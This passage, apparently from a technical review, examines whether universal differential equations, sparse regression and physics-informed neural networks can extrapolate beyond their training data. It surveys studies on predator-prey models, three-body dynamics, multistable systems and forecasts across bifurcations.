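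In the growth example, fitting the learned losses with a library of powers of x would return −0.01x², and the forecast for time 10 would be 99.6. The data are unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from assuming that the losses are a short sum of terms from the library. If the library contained x and x ln x but no x², the regression would return something close to the Gompertz law instead.

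Applying SINDy directly to data requires the rates of change, which are hard to estimate when measurements are noisy or far apart. Rackauckas and colleagues used a UDE to avoid this problem. In the 2020 version of their paper, they simulated predators and prey according to the Lotka-Volterra equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = γxy − δy

The UDE included the breeding term αx and the death term −δy, and its networks were trained on the populations from time 0 to 3, less than one full cycle. Sparse regression, applied only to the networks' output, selected just the missing products of x and y from a library of polynomials and trigonometric functions. The completed equations accurately predicted the later cycles. Plain SINDy, which had to find all four terms from the same short record, failed to recover the equations even when given exact rates of change.

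A later version of the paper tests the method with 61 measurements of the prey and only six of the predators. The method estimated β at about 0.92 (true value 0.9) and γ at about 0.81 (true value 0.8). Rackauckas and colleagues also interpolated the predator data in four different ways and ran plain SINDy on each result, but none of these attempts found the right equation for the predators.

These forecasts are the best-known evidence that UDEs extrapolate, but they came from equations that no longer contained a network. The regression had replaced the network with the product xy, which is valid at any population size if the library and the selection are right. The UDE contributed by isolating the missing term well enough for the regression to identify it.

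The regression often fails to recover the right equations. When Rackauckas and colleagues repeated the training about 500 times, with noise between 0.1 and 5 percent, it succeeded in about half of the runs. They hadn't tuned the method for each case, so a careful user might do better. More worryingly, most of the failed runs they show look successful judging by how well the fitted curves match the data.

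The run printed in SciML's tutorial is one of the failures. For the missing part of the wolf equation, the regression returned 2.1y instead of the true 0.8xy. Adding the known death term, −1.8y, gives dy/dt = 0.3y, so the wolves multiply forever whether or not there are any rabbits. The tutorial later adjusts the coefficients, but not the choice of terms. When the same regression was given the true missing term in place of the network's output, it selected xy for both animals. The library was therefore not at fault, and small errors in the network were enough to make the regression select the wrong terms.

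Starting conditions matter too. A reader of Stochastic Lifestyle reported that the original code found the right model when the predator population started at 0.1 but not when it started at 10, even though training seemed to go well. Rackauckas replied that the SINDy step was the "most finicky" part and suggested other regression methods.

Several groups have since applied the combination to real measurements. Rackauckas and colleagues recovered the product terms from records of hares and lynx around Hudson Bay between 1900 and 1920. *Data-driven model discovery and model selection for noisy biological systems* (2025) applies it to gene activity in single cells, with checks at both steps to choose between rival models. Kaya, Kodragjini and colleagues (2026), in *Universal differential equations for quantifying NF-κB—p53 signaling crosstalk*, used it to measure how two signalling pathways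 in cells influence each other. Real data often have no true formula to compare the result with, so a forecast under new conditions would be a much stronger test than a good fit.

Philipps, Schmid and Hasenauer (2025), in *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*, did have a published formula for comparison. In an established model of a signalling protein, they replaced one reaction with a network and trained it on laboratory data. Symbolic regression correctly selected the one relevant substance from all the network's inputs. But the formula it produced consisted mostly of a constant, 0.8, that the published reaction doesn't contain, and the relevant substance's coefficient was about 150 times too small. The UDE still fitted the measurements reasonably well.

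### Direct comparisons with neural ODEs

A fair test of the known term compares a UDE with a neural ODE on the same data. In *Forecasting N-Body Dynamics*, Suriya, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for three bodies moving under one another's gravity. They simulated the motion at 70 points in time, trained both models on the first part of the series and forecast the rest. Without noise, the UDE needed the first 20 percent of the series to produce a plausible forecast, and the neural ODE needed 90 percent.

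The UDE's equation specified that a body's position changes at the rate given by its velocity, and that its acceleration is the sum of separate pulls from the other bodies. One network, used for every pair, had to learn how the positions and masses of two bodies determine the pull of one on the other. Every moment of the simulation involved six such pulls. The neural ODE's network had a much larger task, because it had to learn how all 18 positions and velocities of the three bodies determine each rate of change.

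The percentages are only approximate, because Suriya and colleagues tried just a few ways of splitting the series. The UDE failed when trained on 10 percent of the series, and the neural ODE failed when trained on 80 percent. They judged whether a forecast was plausible by looking at the plotted paths, and did not report forecast errors. Both models needed more data when the data were noisy, and with the heaviest noise the UDE also failed at 20 percent. The comparison used one simulated system with one set of starting conditions, followed for seven seconds. The simulation also had exactly the structure that the UDE assumed, with no unknown forces.

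The experiment mainly tested extrapolation in time. The UDE's network received the two bodies' positions rather than the distance between them, so the equation did not guarantee that the pull would be the same in another region of space. The masses also never changed. A forecast for heavier bodies or wider orbits would depend on the network's behaviour outside its training range, as with the crowding losses in the growth example.

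Persson and colleagues found no such advantage in their predator-prey tests. They trained on the first half of a noisy simulated series and scored the forecasts on the second half, starting each training method from 100 random sets of weights. With the best of five training methods, the UDE's median squared error was 0.0148, compared with 0.0126 for the neural ODE.

The training method mattered far more than the known terms. A common method is to use the Adam optimiser followed by BFGS, which also uses the curvature of the loss. This gave the UDE its closest fit to the training data, with an error of 0.0053, but a forecast error of 1.52. The neural ODE trained with the same optimisers had a forecast error of only 0.0180. Persson and colleagues found that the UDE had fitted the noise. Its known terms did not prevent this, because the network alongside them was flexible enough to fit every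 measurement.

The two studies don't contradict each other. In the three-body test, the known structure left the network little to learn. In the predator-prey test, the UDE's built-in terms specified only that prey breed and predators die in proportion to their numbers, and training had to estimate both rates. Cycling populations also return to earlier values, so a forecast beyond the training period may stay within the states seen in training. A black-box vector field that is accurate for those states can do well without any known terms.

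Choosing among trained UDEs is a separate problem. Philipps and colleagues simulated glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar, with seven equations whose solutions oscillate indefinitely. A network replaced the term for the use of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They trained on slightly more than one cycle and forecast the next few, repeating the training from 10,000 starting points for each combination of noise and data density. The UDE with the lowest training loss often did not forecast best. In one of their simpler training set-ups, the forecast failed because one concentration exploded soon after the data ended. When data were poor, the selected models often wrongly predicted that the oscillations would die out.

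Better models existed among the 10,000 for every combination, but identifying them required future data, which a forecaster doesn't have. Penalizing large network weights helped most. Successful forecasts were more than four times as likely with a strong penalty as with none. Even then, the learned term did not resemble the true one. The network received all seven concentrations, and because they oscillate in similar ways, many different formulas can fit one cycle about equally well.

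Knowing something about the learned term can help more than knowing more of the other terms. In *Physiology-informed regularisation enables training of universal differential equation systems for biological applications*, de Rooij, Erdős and colleagues (2025) simulated a substance that the body converts into another. Their UDE contained the production of the first substance and the decay of the second, and a network learned the conversion. They trained on 40 minutes of data and tested the forecasts over 400 minutes. Without further constraints, most of 100 fits settled at the wrong final concentrations. A mild penalty for predicting negative concentrations made most of the forecasts accurate. The penalty suits this example particularly well because both substances run down to zero in the true system. Too strong a penalty made the forecasts worse again, and with 80 minutes of data or more,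 the penalty made little difference.

They then trained a UDE on the average blood sugar of 903 people during the four hours after a meal. The network had to learn how fast sugar from the meal enters the blood, which nobody had measured, but the researchers knew how much sugar the meal contained. They therefore penalised the network if the sugar entering the blood over eight hours did not add up to the meal's total, or if the rate of entry became negative. With these penalties, the blood sugar predicted by the fitted models tended to return to about the fasting level. Without them, some predictions never settled, and the others settled as much as 0.5 millimoles per litre away from that level. The penalty on total sugar also constrains the network during the last four of the eight hours, when there are no measurements.

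## Why does an equation used only as a training penalty often fail to help?

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is an ordinary network that takes a time t, and often a position x, and returns a predicted state u. The equation appears only in the training loss, so the trained network does not contain it.

For a swing that moves through small angles and gradually slows down, the equation is

d²u/dt² + 2δ du/dt + ω₀² u = 0

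Here u is the angle, δ sets how quickly the motion fades, and ω₀ sets how fast the swing oscillates. If we put the network's output in place of u, the left-hand side gives the *residual* R(t), which is zero wherever the output obeys the equation. Software can calculate the derivatives from the network's own formula. The loss is then

L = (1/N) Σ |u(tᵢ) − uᵢ|² + λ (1/M) Σ |R(sⱼ)|²

The first sum compares the output with N measurements uᵢ. The second adds the squared residual at M *collocation points*, which are times the modeller picks. λ sets how much the equation counts. When the equation involves space as well as time, further terms penalise errors in the initial state and at the edges of the region.

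No term in the loss acts outside the region of the collocation points. Suppose the equation is du/dt = −u, u starts at 1, and all the collocation points lie between times 0 and 1. The true solution, e^(−t), has a loss of zero. So does e^(−t) + 10 max(0, t − 1)², because the extra part is zero until time 1. At time 2 the two curves are at 0.14 and 10.14. Since both have the same loss, the network's behaviour after time 1 depends on its architecture and training, as it would for any black-box network.

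According to *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of AI methods in physics, PINNs can "in principle" extrapolate beyond their training data, but any such prediction should be validated. This claim has some basis because a tanh network is so smooth that, for an equation like the swing's, a residual of exactly zero over a whole interval would be zero everywhere. But training only makes the residual small, and even with functions this smooth, a small residual on the interval allows large errors outside it.

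In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, Kumar (2025) tested this on the damped equation above, using a solution that oscillates about three times per second. The PINN had ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds and 30 collocation points spread over the first second. It matched the exact solution throughout that second, then drifted, and by two seconds it had lost the oscillation.

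A solver would have kept working at 1.5 seconds, because it applies the equation at every step. The PINN doesn't compute its prediction for 1.5 seconds from its prediction for 1.4. Its weights describe a single curve, so it also has to be retrained for a different starting angle or rope length, as Kumar points out.

### Failures between the collocation points

PINNs can fail even inside the region where the penalty applies. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues tested a PINN on the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a wave moving at speed β without changing shape. The PINN's error was about 1 percent at speeds of 1 and 10, but 75 percent at 20 and 96 percent at 40.

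The network could represent the faster waves. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues started training at a low wave speed and raised it gradually, or trained on short stretches of time one after another, the error fell by up to a factor of 10 to 100. They concluded that the equation penalty makes the loss very hard to minimise.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, explain the failure on the same equation differently. They plotted the residual both at the collocation points and between them. In the part of the region where the PINN had gone wrong, the residual dipped at each point and rose again in between, so the network satisfied the equation almost only at the points used in training.

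One remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual as well, so that the residual can't be small at one point and large right beside it. On a wave equation, a PINN running at high numerical precision failed with 144 collocation points without this penalty but succeeded with it. Earlier researchers had succeeded with 10,201 points. The older explanation still seems right for some equations. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes materials separating into two phases, the loss stalled at both the training points and fresh points, and higher precision fixed most of the problem.

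So failures inside and outside the region can have much the same cause. More points or a flatter residual can prevent failures between points, but neither helps at times after the last point.

### Failures beyond the last point

Early attempts to improve PINNs' predictions at later times mostly changed how the networks were trained. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *DPM* (2021), trained on the first half of a time range and tested on the last fifth. They noticed that the equation penalty stopped falling during training and thought this was why the forecasts were poor. Their method adjusts each training step so that the penalty keeps falling until it is below a threshold.

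One test was Burgers' equation, ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x², a simple model of a fluid in which a smooth wave steepens into a sharp front. The viscosity ν limits how sharp the front gets. The new method reduced the *relative L² error* from 0.329 to 0.092 on this equation and from 0.350 to 0.182 on the Allen–Cahn equation. This measure is the overall size of the error divided by the overall size of the true solution, so always predicting zero would score 1.

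Kim and colleagues chose their settings and decided when to stop training by comparing forecasts with the true solution in the interval between the training and test periods, but a forecaster doesn't have that solution.

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, later trained 77 networks with this method and 60 without it on Burgers' equation. On average, the networks trained with the method extrapolated considerably worse. But their results also varied more, and some extrapolated better than every network trained without it. Selecting the best networks using data from later times could therefore explain much of the original improvement.

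Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *On the generalization of PINNs outside the training domain*, compared different settings instead. They trained 100 networks per setting from different random starts, mainly on a one-dimensional equation whose solution is a sum of five sine waves. They scored each setting by the length of the stretch outside the training region where even the worst network stayed accurate, divided by the length of the training region.

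Predictions were good just outside the training region but soon became unreliable farther out. Adding collocation points made little difference once there were enough to learn the solution. Outside the region, very wide networks tended to overshoot, while deep ones flattened to a constant. Smaller training regions scored better, although the score is divided by the region's length, which favours them. Networks with sine activations, trained with an optimiser that uses curvature, continued the solution with roughly the right frequencies, which makes sense because the solution was made of sines.

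### Shifting frequencies

Neural networks learn slow variations more easily than rapid ones, so Bonfanti and colleagues, among others, suspected that high frequencies caused the failures. Fesser and colleagues tested this on seven equations, usually training up to time 0.5 and testing up to time 1.

One test used an equation whose solution is e^(−t) × (sin x + sin 2x/2 + … + sin Kx/K), so that raising K adds higher frequencies. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) extrapolated it well even at K = 20. On Burgers' equation, where they extrapolated badly, most of the error was in the low frequencies. Networks designed to learn high frequencies did no better there, with errors between 0.54 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 for a standard PINN.

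A change in which frequencies the solution contained did predict failure. At any moment, the solution is a sum of waves along x. The *Fourier spectrum* lists the strength of each frequency, and its *support* is the set of frequencies present. In the equation with K sine waves, every wave fades at the same rate, so the support and the waves' relative strengths stay the same. The solution to Burgers' equation starts as a single sine wave and gains more and more high frequencies as its front steepens.

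To measure such a shift, Fesser and colleagues scale each spectrum to add up to 1 and compare the running totals. If all the strength is at frequency 1 and half of it later moves to frequency 2, the running totals are 1 and 1 before the move and 0.5 and 1 after it. The distance is the sum of the differences, 0.5. They then add up these distances over pairs of training and test times, giving more weight to pairs close together in time.

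Across 50 versions of Burgers' equation and 50 of the Allen–Cahn equation, larger shifts went with larger extrapolation errors.

They also tried *transfer learning* as a remedy. They first trained one network on several related equations, such as Burgers' equation with three different viscosities. Then they froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on the target equation. The table gives the relative L² errors after time 0.5.

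| Target equation | Does the spectrum shift? | No transfer | Related equations up to time 0.5 | Related equations up to time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Yes | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.072 |
| Schrödinger, real part | Yes | 0.944 | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Schrödinger, imaginary part | Yes | 4.276 | 2.963 | 2.074 |
| Diffusion–reaction | No | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.043 |

Transfer learning helped only where the spectrum shifted, and it made the Burgers network less accurate inside the training region. The best results came from networks already trained on related equations at the later times, so their task was much easier than extrapolation.

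The low error in the last row doesn't show that the PINN had learned the law. That solution keeps its shape and fades smoothly, so a network can get it nearly right by continuing a gentle decline for another half unit of time. Even in the favourable cases, the error grew exponentially after time 0.5. A steady spectrum along x can't be enough in general either, because Kumar's swing has no x and its PINN still lost the oscillation.

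A success in plasma physics may be similar. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025) describes a PINN that was given simulation data only from early times but correctly predicted Landau damping (the fading of a wave in a plasma) at late times. The example was one-dimensional, and high-frequency behaviour is likely to cause more trouble, according to the review.

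### Newer remedies

*Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2025) trains each network on a single equation up to time 0.5, then retrains the last layer on 80 collocation points between 0.5 and 0.8, chosen where the residual is largest. The test error, measured between 0.8 and 1, fell from 0.20 to 0.12 on the Allen–Cahn equation, from 0.15 to 0.08 on the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves, and from 0.09 to 0.06 on Burgers' equation.

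Some of this reduction in error came from a more flexible activation in the last layer. On the Allen–Cahn equation, retraining alone reduced the error only to 0.17. The retraining also moved the edge of the penalised region from 0.5 to 0.8, so the network had a much shorter distance to extrapolate.

Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, predict how heat spreads through a rod, extending the range of the predictions step by step. They build the temperatures at the rod's ends into the network's formula and use the square root of time as an input, because the distance heat penetrates is proportional to it. They report accurate predictions beyond the original range. However, at each step of the validated phase, they adjust the method until it agrees with the exact solution. In a real application, they would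 have to assume that the trend in those adjustments continues.

A stronger result comes from moving some of the knowledge out of the penalty and into the architecture. Poudel, Kadeethum and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions*, write the prediction as

u(x, t) = u_s(x) + e^(−λt) g(x, t)

Here u_s is the steady state that the system eventually reaches, which often takes much less computation to find than the full history. A network supplies g, which stays between −1 and 1. The second term shrinks to zero as time passes, whatever the network outputs.

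In a heat-equation experiment with training up to time 0.5 and testing up to time 5, a standard PINN's error kept growing, while the new model converged to the steady state. The new model learned a decay rate λ of 0.986, very close to the true rate of 0.987 for the slowest-fading part of the solution. When the steady state was supplied without the fading factor, the error grew throughout the test period.

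This works because the modeller knows that the system will settle down in the later period, and where it will settle. For predator and prey populations that cycle forever, the same formula would wrongly predict that the cycles die out.

### Enlarging the region

Collocation points need no measurements, however, so a modeller who wants predictions up to time 2 can place points up to time 2. Kumar's PINN was right for more than half a second after its last measurement because it had collocation points there. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) also proves that a suitably regularised PINN can use the equation to fill in parts of its region that have no data.

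Applying the penalty over a larger region is often sensible. But the network is then solving the equation within that region, and its accuracy there does not indicate how it would behave beyond the new edge. The modeller also has to know in advance how far the predictions need to go.

If the equation is fully known, a conventional solver can do the same job. On a one-dimensional wave equation, Kumar found that a conventional solver took 6 milliseconds, while the PINN took 582 seconds to train and was less accurate. Solvers suit such simple problems particularly well. PINNs are more attractive for problems with complicated shapes or many dimensions, where setting up a grid is difficult.

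Extra collocation points help much less if part of the equation is unknown. If a second network supplies the missing term, training can bring the residual to zero in a regime with no measurements by changing either the predicted state or that term, so many different forecasts satisfy the penalty equally well.

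## Can data from one regime determine behaviour in another?

Some neurons can either rest or fire repeatedly under the same conditions. A strong enough pulse of current sets a resting neuron of this kind firing, and it keeps firing after the pulse ends. Suppose a researcher records only the resting neuron and its recovery from weak pulses, then fits a model that reproduces every recording. The model can be relied on to predict the firing only if the data and the model's assumptions together leave one possible answer.

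### Attractors, basins and bifurcations

An *attractor* is a set of states that a system settles into and then doesn't leave. The neuron's resting state is a single-point attractor, called a *stable fixed point*. Repeated firing is a closed-loop attractor, called a *limit cycle*, which the neuron goes round once per spike. Chaotic attractors have more complicated shapes, and motion on them never repeats. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead to it. A system with two or more attractors is *multistable*.

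A pulse can move the neuron from one basin to another without changing its equation, but a lasting change in a parameter, such as a steady current, changes the equation. If the current rises far enough, the resting state may disappear, and the neuron will fire from any starting state. A qualitative change of this kind at a critical parameter value is a *bifurcation*. Many tipping points in ecosystems and the climate are bifurcations.

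Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) asked in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* whether a model trained on data from some basins of attraction can predict behaviour in the others. They think most complex systems in nature are multistable, but they counted only three uses of an explicitly multistable system in 59 papers on learning dynamics from data.

Their main test case is the Duffing system:

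dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10

We can picture it as a ball rolling with friction through two valleys, where x is the ball's position and y is its speed. The ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, and a hilltop at x = 0 separates the valleys.

### Scoring a model on every basin

Modellers usually score a forecast by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and true paths. This is a poor test for a chaotic system. If the gap between two paths doubles every unit of time, a starting error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 units, so even a model with exactly the right equation would score badly. A low mean squared error also doesn't guarantee the model has the right long-run behaviour or number of attractors.

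Göring and colleagues propose two other measures. To calculate the *statistical error*, they run the true system and the model from the same starting state and record how much time each spends in each part of the state space. They then measure how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, and combine the results over many starting states. Two chaotic paths can separate completely and still match on this measure if they visit the same places equally often.

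The *topological error* is the share of starting states from which the model's long-run behaviour is wrong. The behaviour counts as right only if the model's attractor lies close to the true one, its *Lyapunov exponents* (the rates at which nearby paths separate or converge) have the correct signs, and the largest exponent is within 25 percent of its true value.

They prove that if a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. The proof assumes a bounded state space and connected basins that fill it except for a set of zero volume. In the two-valley system, the basins have equal areas in any region symmetric about the hilltop, so a model that misses one valley has a topological error of about one half in such a region.

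This theorem follows almost directly from how the errors are defined. Basin volume is also an imperfect measure of importance, since an ecosystem's collapsed state might have a small basin and still matter most.

### What one basin leaves open

Göring and colleagues call a problem *strictly learnable* if every model that is perfect in the training basins is also perfect in the others. Whether this holds depends on which models are allowed. They prove that strict learnability fails for the class of all vector fields with continuous first derivatives, which is the natural class for a black-box network flexible enough to approximate any of them.

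The proof starts from the true vector field and picks a small region inside an unseen basin, away from its attractor. Inside this region, they replace the true rates of change with ones that lead to an arbitrary point, and blend the two smoothly at the edge:

g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x) (s(x) − f(x))

Here f is the true field and s is the false one. The function Λ is 1 in the middle of the region and falls smoothly to 0 at its edge. g and f are identical in the training basin, so no amount of perfect data from that basin can distinguish them. But under g, a ball that enters the altered region can come to rest at a point where the true system has no attractor. That point could be almost anywhere in the region, so infinitely many wrong fields fit the data perfectly.

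The theorem assumes that the system is multistable and that some part of the unseen region can't be reached from some other part by following the system's paths. It holds for any loss function. But it describes which models the data rule out, so it doesn't prove that training will produce a bad one.

It also depends on being able to change a function in one place without affecting it elsewhere, which is impossible for the holomorphic functions that Adcock and colleagues studied. If the true field were that smooth, exact data from one basin would determine the rest, though noisy data might not.

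By contrast, Göring and colleagues prove that a library method such as SINDy can usually determine the behaviour in every basin from a single trajectory in one basin, provided the true vector field is a weighted sum of functions in its library.

The exception is a trajectory that satisfies an equation made from the library's terms. For example, if every measurement lies on the circle x² + y² = 1, then x² + y² − 1 is zero at every data point. Adding any multiple of it to the learned equation leaves the fit unchanged but alters the predictions everywhere off the circle. A library with all terms up to third order has three independent combinations that are zero on the circle.

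For some systems, every trajectory has this problem. For example, a frictionless swing at small angles always traces an ellipse. A modeller can check for the problem with a short matrix calculation on the data, then look for a different trajectory or remove terms from the library.

The theorem also assumes data without noise, and small errors were enough to mislead the regression in SciML's wolf example.

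### Trained on one valley

Göring and colleagues tested three black-box methods on the two-valley system. They trained each 50 times on four trajectories from a single basin, then tested it on starting states from both basins. For comparison, they trained models on data from both basins and ran SINDy on data from one.

| Method | Trained on one basin | Statistical error when trained on both |
|---|---|---|
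| Reservoir computer | Fails in the unseen basin | 0.0027 |
| Neural ODE | Fails in the unseen basin | 0.0021 |
| Recurrent network | Fails in the unseen basin | 0.0014 |
| SINDy with cubic terms | Correct in both basins | Not reported |
| SINDy without cubic terms | Correct at most near the data | Not reported |

The black-box methods could represent both basins, since they learned them easily when trained on data from both. Göring and colleagues also gave the recurrent network more data from one basin, but this did not improve its predictions in the other. The neural ODE, which has no built-in physics, failed in the unseen basin as the other black-box methods did.

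SINDy's result depended on the cubic term because a force with only constant, linear and squared terms can't have two stable positions, whatever its coefficients. Such a force can be zero at no more than two positions, and at most one of those is stable.

The results were similar for a three-variable system with two chaotic attractors. The black-box models failed to generalise from training data in one basin, and the neural ODE's predictions diverged for many starting states. SINDy recovered both attractors from one basin's data when its library contained the right second-order terms.

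Göring and colleagues also looked at why training so rarely finds a model that works in both basins. One reason is that modellers normally start with small random weights, which give an untrained recurrent network just one fixed point. Larger weights produce more attractors but make the network almost impossible to train.

Training itself is a bigger problem. In one experiment, 20 recurrent networks that were already accurate in both valleys were each retrained 20 times on data from only one. The statistical error in the other valley rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training valley hardly changed. Without data from the other valley, weight changes that ruined predictions there no longer increased the loss, so the optimiser did not avoid them.

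### How little structure is enough?

Having a library that contains all the right terms is close to knowing the whole law. Göring and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply such a library for the brain or the climate, and adding every plausible term would leave too many coefficients undetermined. But weaker assumptions are sometimes enough for data from one regime to determine behaviour in another.

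Suppose a modeller of the two-valley system knows the friction, and knows that the remaining force depends only on the ball's position:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y/2 + NN(x)

If the ball starts at rest at x = −6, it rolls through the left valley, crosses the hilltop and settles in the right valley. This trajectory lies entirely in the right valley's basin, but it passes through every position between −6 and 3.16, so the data include the force throughout the left valley. A model that fits these data well would predict that a slower ball comes to rest in the left valley, although no ball in the data did.

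A neural ODE can't make the same use of this trajectory. Its network takes both position and speed as inputs, and the ball moves fast all the way through the left valley. The network therefore gets no data on what happens there at low speed, which determines whether a ball stops.

Data from one basin can constrain this UDE in the other because the model assumes that the learned force is the same at every speed. The known friction term isn't enough by itself. If the network also received the speed, the false attractor from the proof could reappear inside the learned term.

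### Models of a whole family of systems

Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, look for similarly weak assumptions that help when a parameter changes. They train one model on a family of systems that differ only in the value of a *control parameter* p, such as the strength of heating. Each system gets its own number l, called a *feature*, and every weight in its network has the form

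θ = θ_c + l θ_v

All the systems share θ_c and θ_v. Training can find the features l without the values of p, and other researchers have found that these features often follow p closely. Forecasting at a new value of p does require the parameter values, because Trede and colleagues fit a simple curve to the relation between p and l and extend it.

They identify three ways such models differ from real systems. One concerns the *Jacobian*, a table of how strongly each rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. In a continuous-time model, small disturbances around a fixed point fade if every *eigenvalue* of the Jacobian has a negative real part. If any real part rises above zero, the fixed point becomes unstable.

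In real systems, a control parameter usually affects few entries of the Jacobian, because it sets the strength of a single mechanism. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of heated air, is an example:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The heating parameter ρ appears in only one of the Jacobian's nine entries, the one for the effect of x on dy/dt. In the standard epidemic model, the infection rate appears in two entries.

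In the learned model, however, changing l changes every weight, so it can change every entry of the Jacobian. Part of this learned dependence may match the real mechanism, but the rest is spurious. If the spurious part has size ε, it can move the eigenvalues by at most

κ |αp| ε

where α converts the parameter into the feature and κ measures how sensitive the eigenvalues are to errors in the Jacobian. This limit grows in proportion to p, so a minor error near the data can become a serious one farther away.

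For example, suppose the true eigenvalue is −0.5 for every p, but the model's eigenvalue is −0.5 + 0.02p. If the training data cover p = 0 to 5, the model's eigenvalue is off by at most 0.1 in that range, and disturbances still fade. At p = 25 the model's eigenvalue reaches zero, and the model predicts a bifurcation that doesn't exist.

Trede and colleagues describe the spurious part as unconstrained by the data. This is a little too strong, since a small error could go unnoticed but a large enough one would also spoil the predictions within the training range.

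To address this, they leave θ_c free but penalise the entries of θ_v and restrict it to a low-rank form, so that the feature affects as little of the model as possible. The modeller must assume that the parameter acts on few parts of the system, but doesn't need to know which ones.

They tested it on the Lorenz system with training data at 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where the system always settles at one of two fixed points. They then forecast its behaviour at 30 values up to 35, which is beyond the onset of chaos at about 24.7. Neural ODEs trained without the penalty failed at this transition, while those trained with it still matched the true behaviour well into the chaotic range. Recurrent networks gave a similar result. At ρ = 29, the penalised network produced a chaotic attractor, and the ordinary one settled at a fixed point.

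### Moving a fixed point without changing its stability

A parameter can move a fixed point and change the dynamics around it at different rates. A model with only one feature ties the two together. The simplest case has a single variable:

dz/dt = (w₀ + l w₁) z + (h₀ + l h₁)

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the fixed point

z* = −(h₀ + l h₁)/(w₀ + l w₁)

The rate w₀ + l w₁ changes linearly with l, but the fixed point levels off at −h₁/w₁ as l grows. If the true fixed point keeps moving, the model must eventually mispredict either the fixed point's position or its stability.

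Trede and colleagues prove a more general version. If a one-feature model's Jacobian grows in the right way, its fixed point moves at most logarithmically as its parameter grows when activations are bounded, as with tanh, and approaches a limit with activations like ReLU. The Lorenz system's nonzero fixed points, at x = ±√(8(ρ − 1)/3), instead move outward without limit as ρ increases. The theorem is about very large parameter values, so the mismatch may be small just outside the training range.

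Trede and colleagues use *feature splitting*, where one of two features controls only the weights that affect the Jacobian. The other controls only the constant terms, which shift the vector field without changing the Jacobian. Adding a second feature without this split doesn't solve the problem, because both features can then affect every weight, which leaves more room for spurious dependence.

The experiment used the Selkov model, a two-variable description of how cells break down sugar. The training data covered 15 values of the inflow b between 0.8 and 1.1, where the system always settles at a fixed point, and the test data covered 15 values between 0.3 and 0.8. The other parameter was 0.1, and at that value the system oscillates when b is between about 0.42 and 0.79.

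The models with feature splitting predicted both the start of the oscillations and the return to a fixed point at lower b. Their median error over ten runs was clearly lower than that of models with one feature or two unsplit features. The first bifurcation was just outside the training range. The second was a harder test because it was 0.38 from the nearest training value, more than the width of the training range.

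How much each remedy helped depended on the system. In the Selkov model, feature splitting accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the penalty gave no consistent further gain. This makes sense because the inflow is a constant term, so it doesn't appear in the Jacobian. In the Lorenz system, feature splitting alone didn't prevent failure, and using both remedies gave the lowest error. Both tests used simulated data, and in both the parameter entered the equations in the simple way that the method assumes.

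### A limit for models that move in steps

The third mismatch affects only models that jump from one time step to the next, such as recurrent networks. If dx/dt = px, a step of length Δt multiplies x by

e^(pΔt) = 1 + pΔt + ½p²Δt² + …

A network whose multiplier changes linearly with its feature can match 1 + pΔt but not the squared term, (pΔt)²/2. With Δt = 0.1, the missing term is 0.005 at p = 1 and 0.045 at p = 3.

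Trede and colleagues use this to calculate how far such a model can extrapolate. If its Jacobian is Ĵ₀ + l Ĵ₁, the estimated error is

R(l) = ½(Ĵ₀ − I + l Ĵ₁)²

where I is the identity matrix. The modeller chooses a tolerance and treats forecasts as unreliable wherever the size of R(l) exceeds it.

This limit, like the ceiling of an LSTM, can be calculated from a trained model's weights before the model makes any forecasts. But it covers only one source of error, so a model within the limit can still be wrong because of spurious dependence or a badly placed fixed point. It also assumes that the model has learned the linear part of the dependence correctly. Trede and colleagues derive the limit but report no experiment that tests it.

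### Black-box forecasts across bifurcations

Neural ODEs can sometimes predict a new regime without any of these remedies. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Learning and Extrapolating System Dynamics Across Bifurcations* (2025), van Tegelen, van Voorn and colleagues gave the network the parameter α as an extra input, so it learned dz/dt = f(z, α) from data at several values of α.

For the Lorenz system, they trained a model on 16 non-chaotic time series at eight values of the heating parameter. The model correctly forecast that chaos would appear, and at close to the right parameter value, although its chaotic trajectories didn't match the true ones exactly. They also trained a model on ten chaotic trajectories of the Rössler system, another standard example, and it forecast the regular cycles at lower parameter values. The bifurcations between these cycles were slightly out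 of place, and the model predicted one that doesn't exist.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Göring and colleagues, which states only that some models fit the data perfectly and fail elsewhere. They also tested a different forecasting task, keeping the equation fixed and using states in an unseen basin, whereas van Tegelen and colleagues changed a parameter. When a parameter changes, the training data may already cover the states that matter.

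A standard example makes this clearer:

dx/dt = px − x³

When p is negative, x always returns to 0. When p is positive, 0 is unstable and x settles at √p or −√p. The behaviour changes abruptly at p = 0, but at any given x, its rate of change varies linearly with p.

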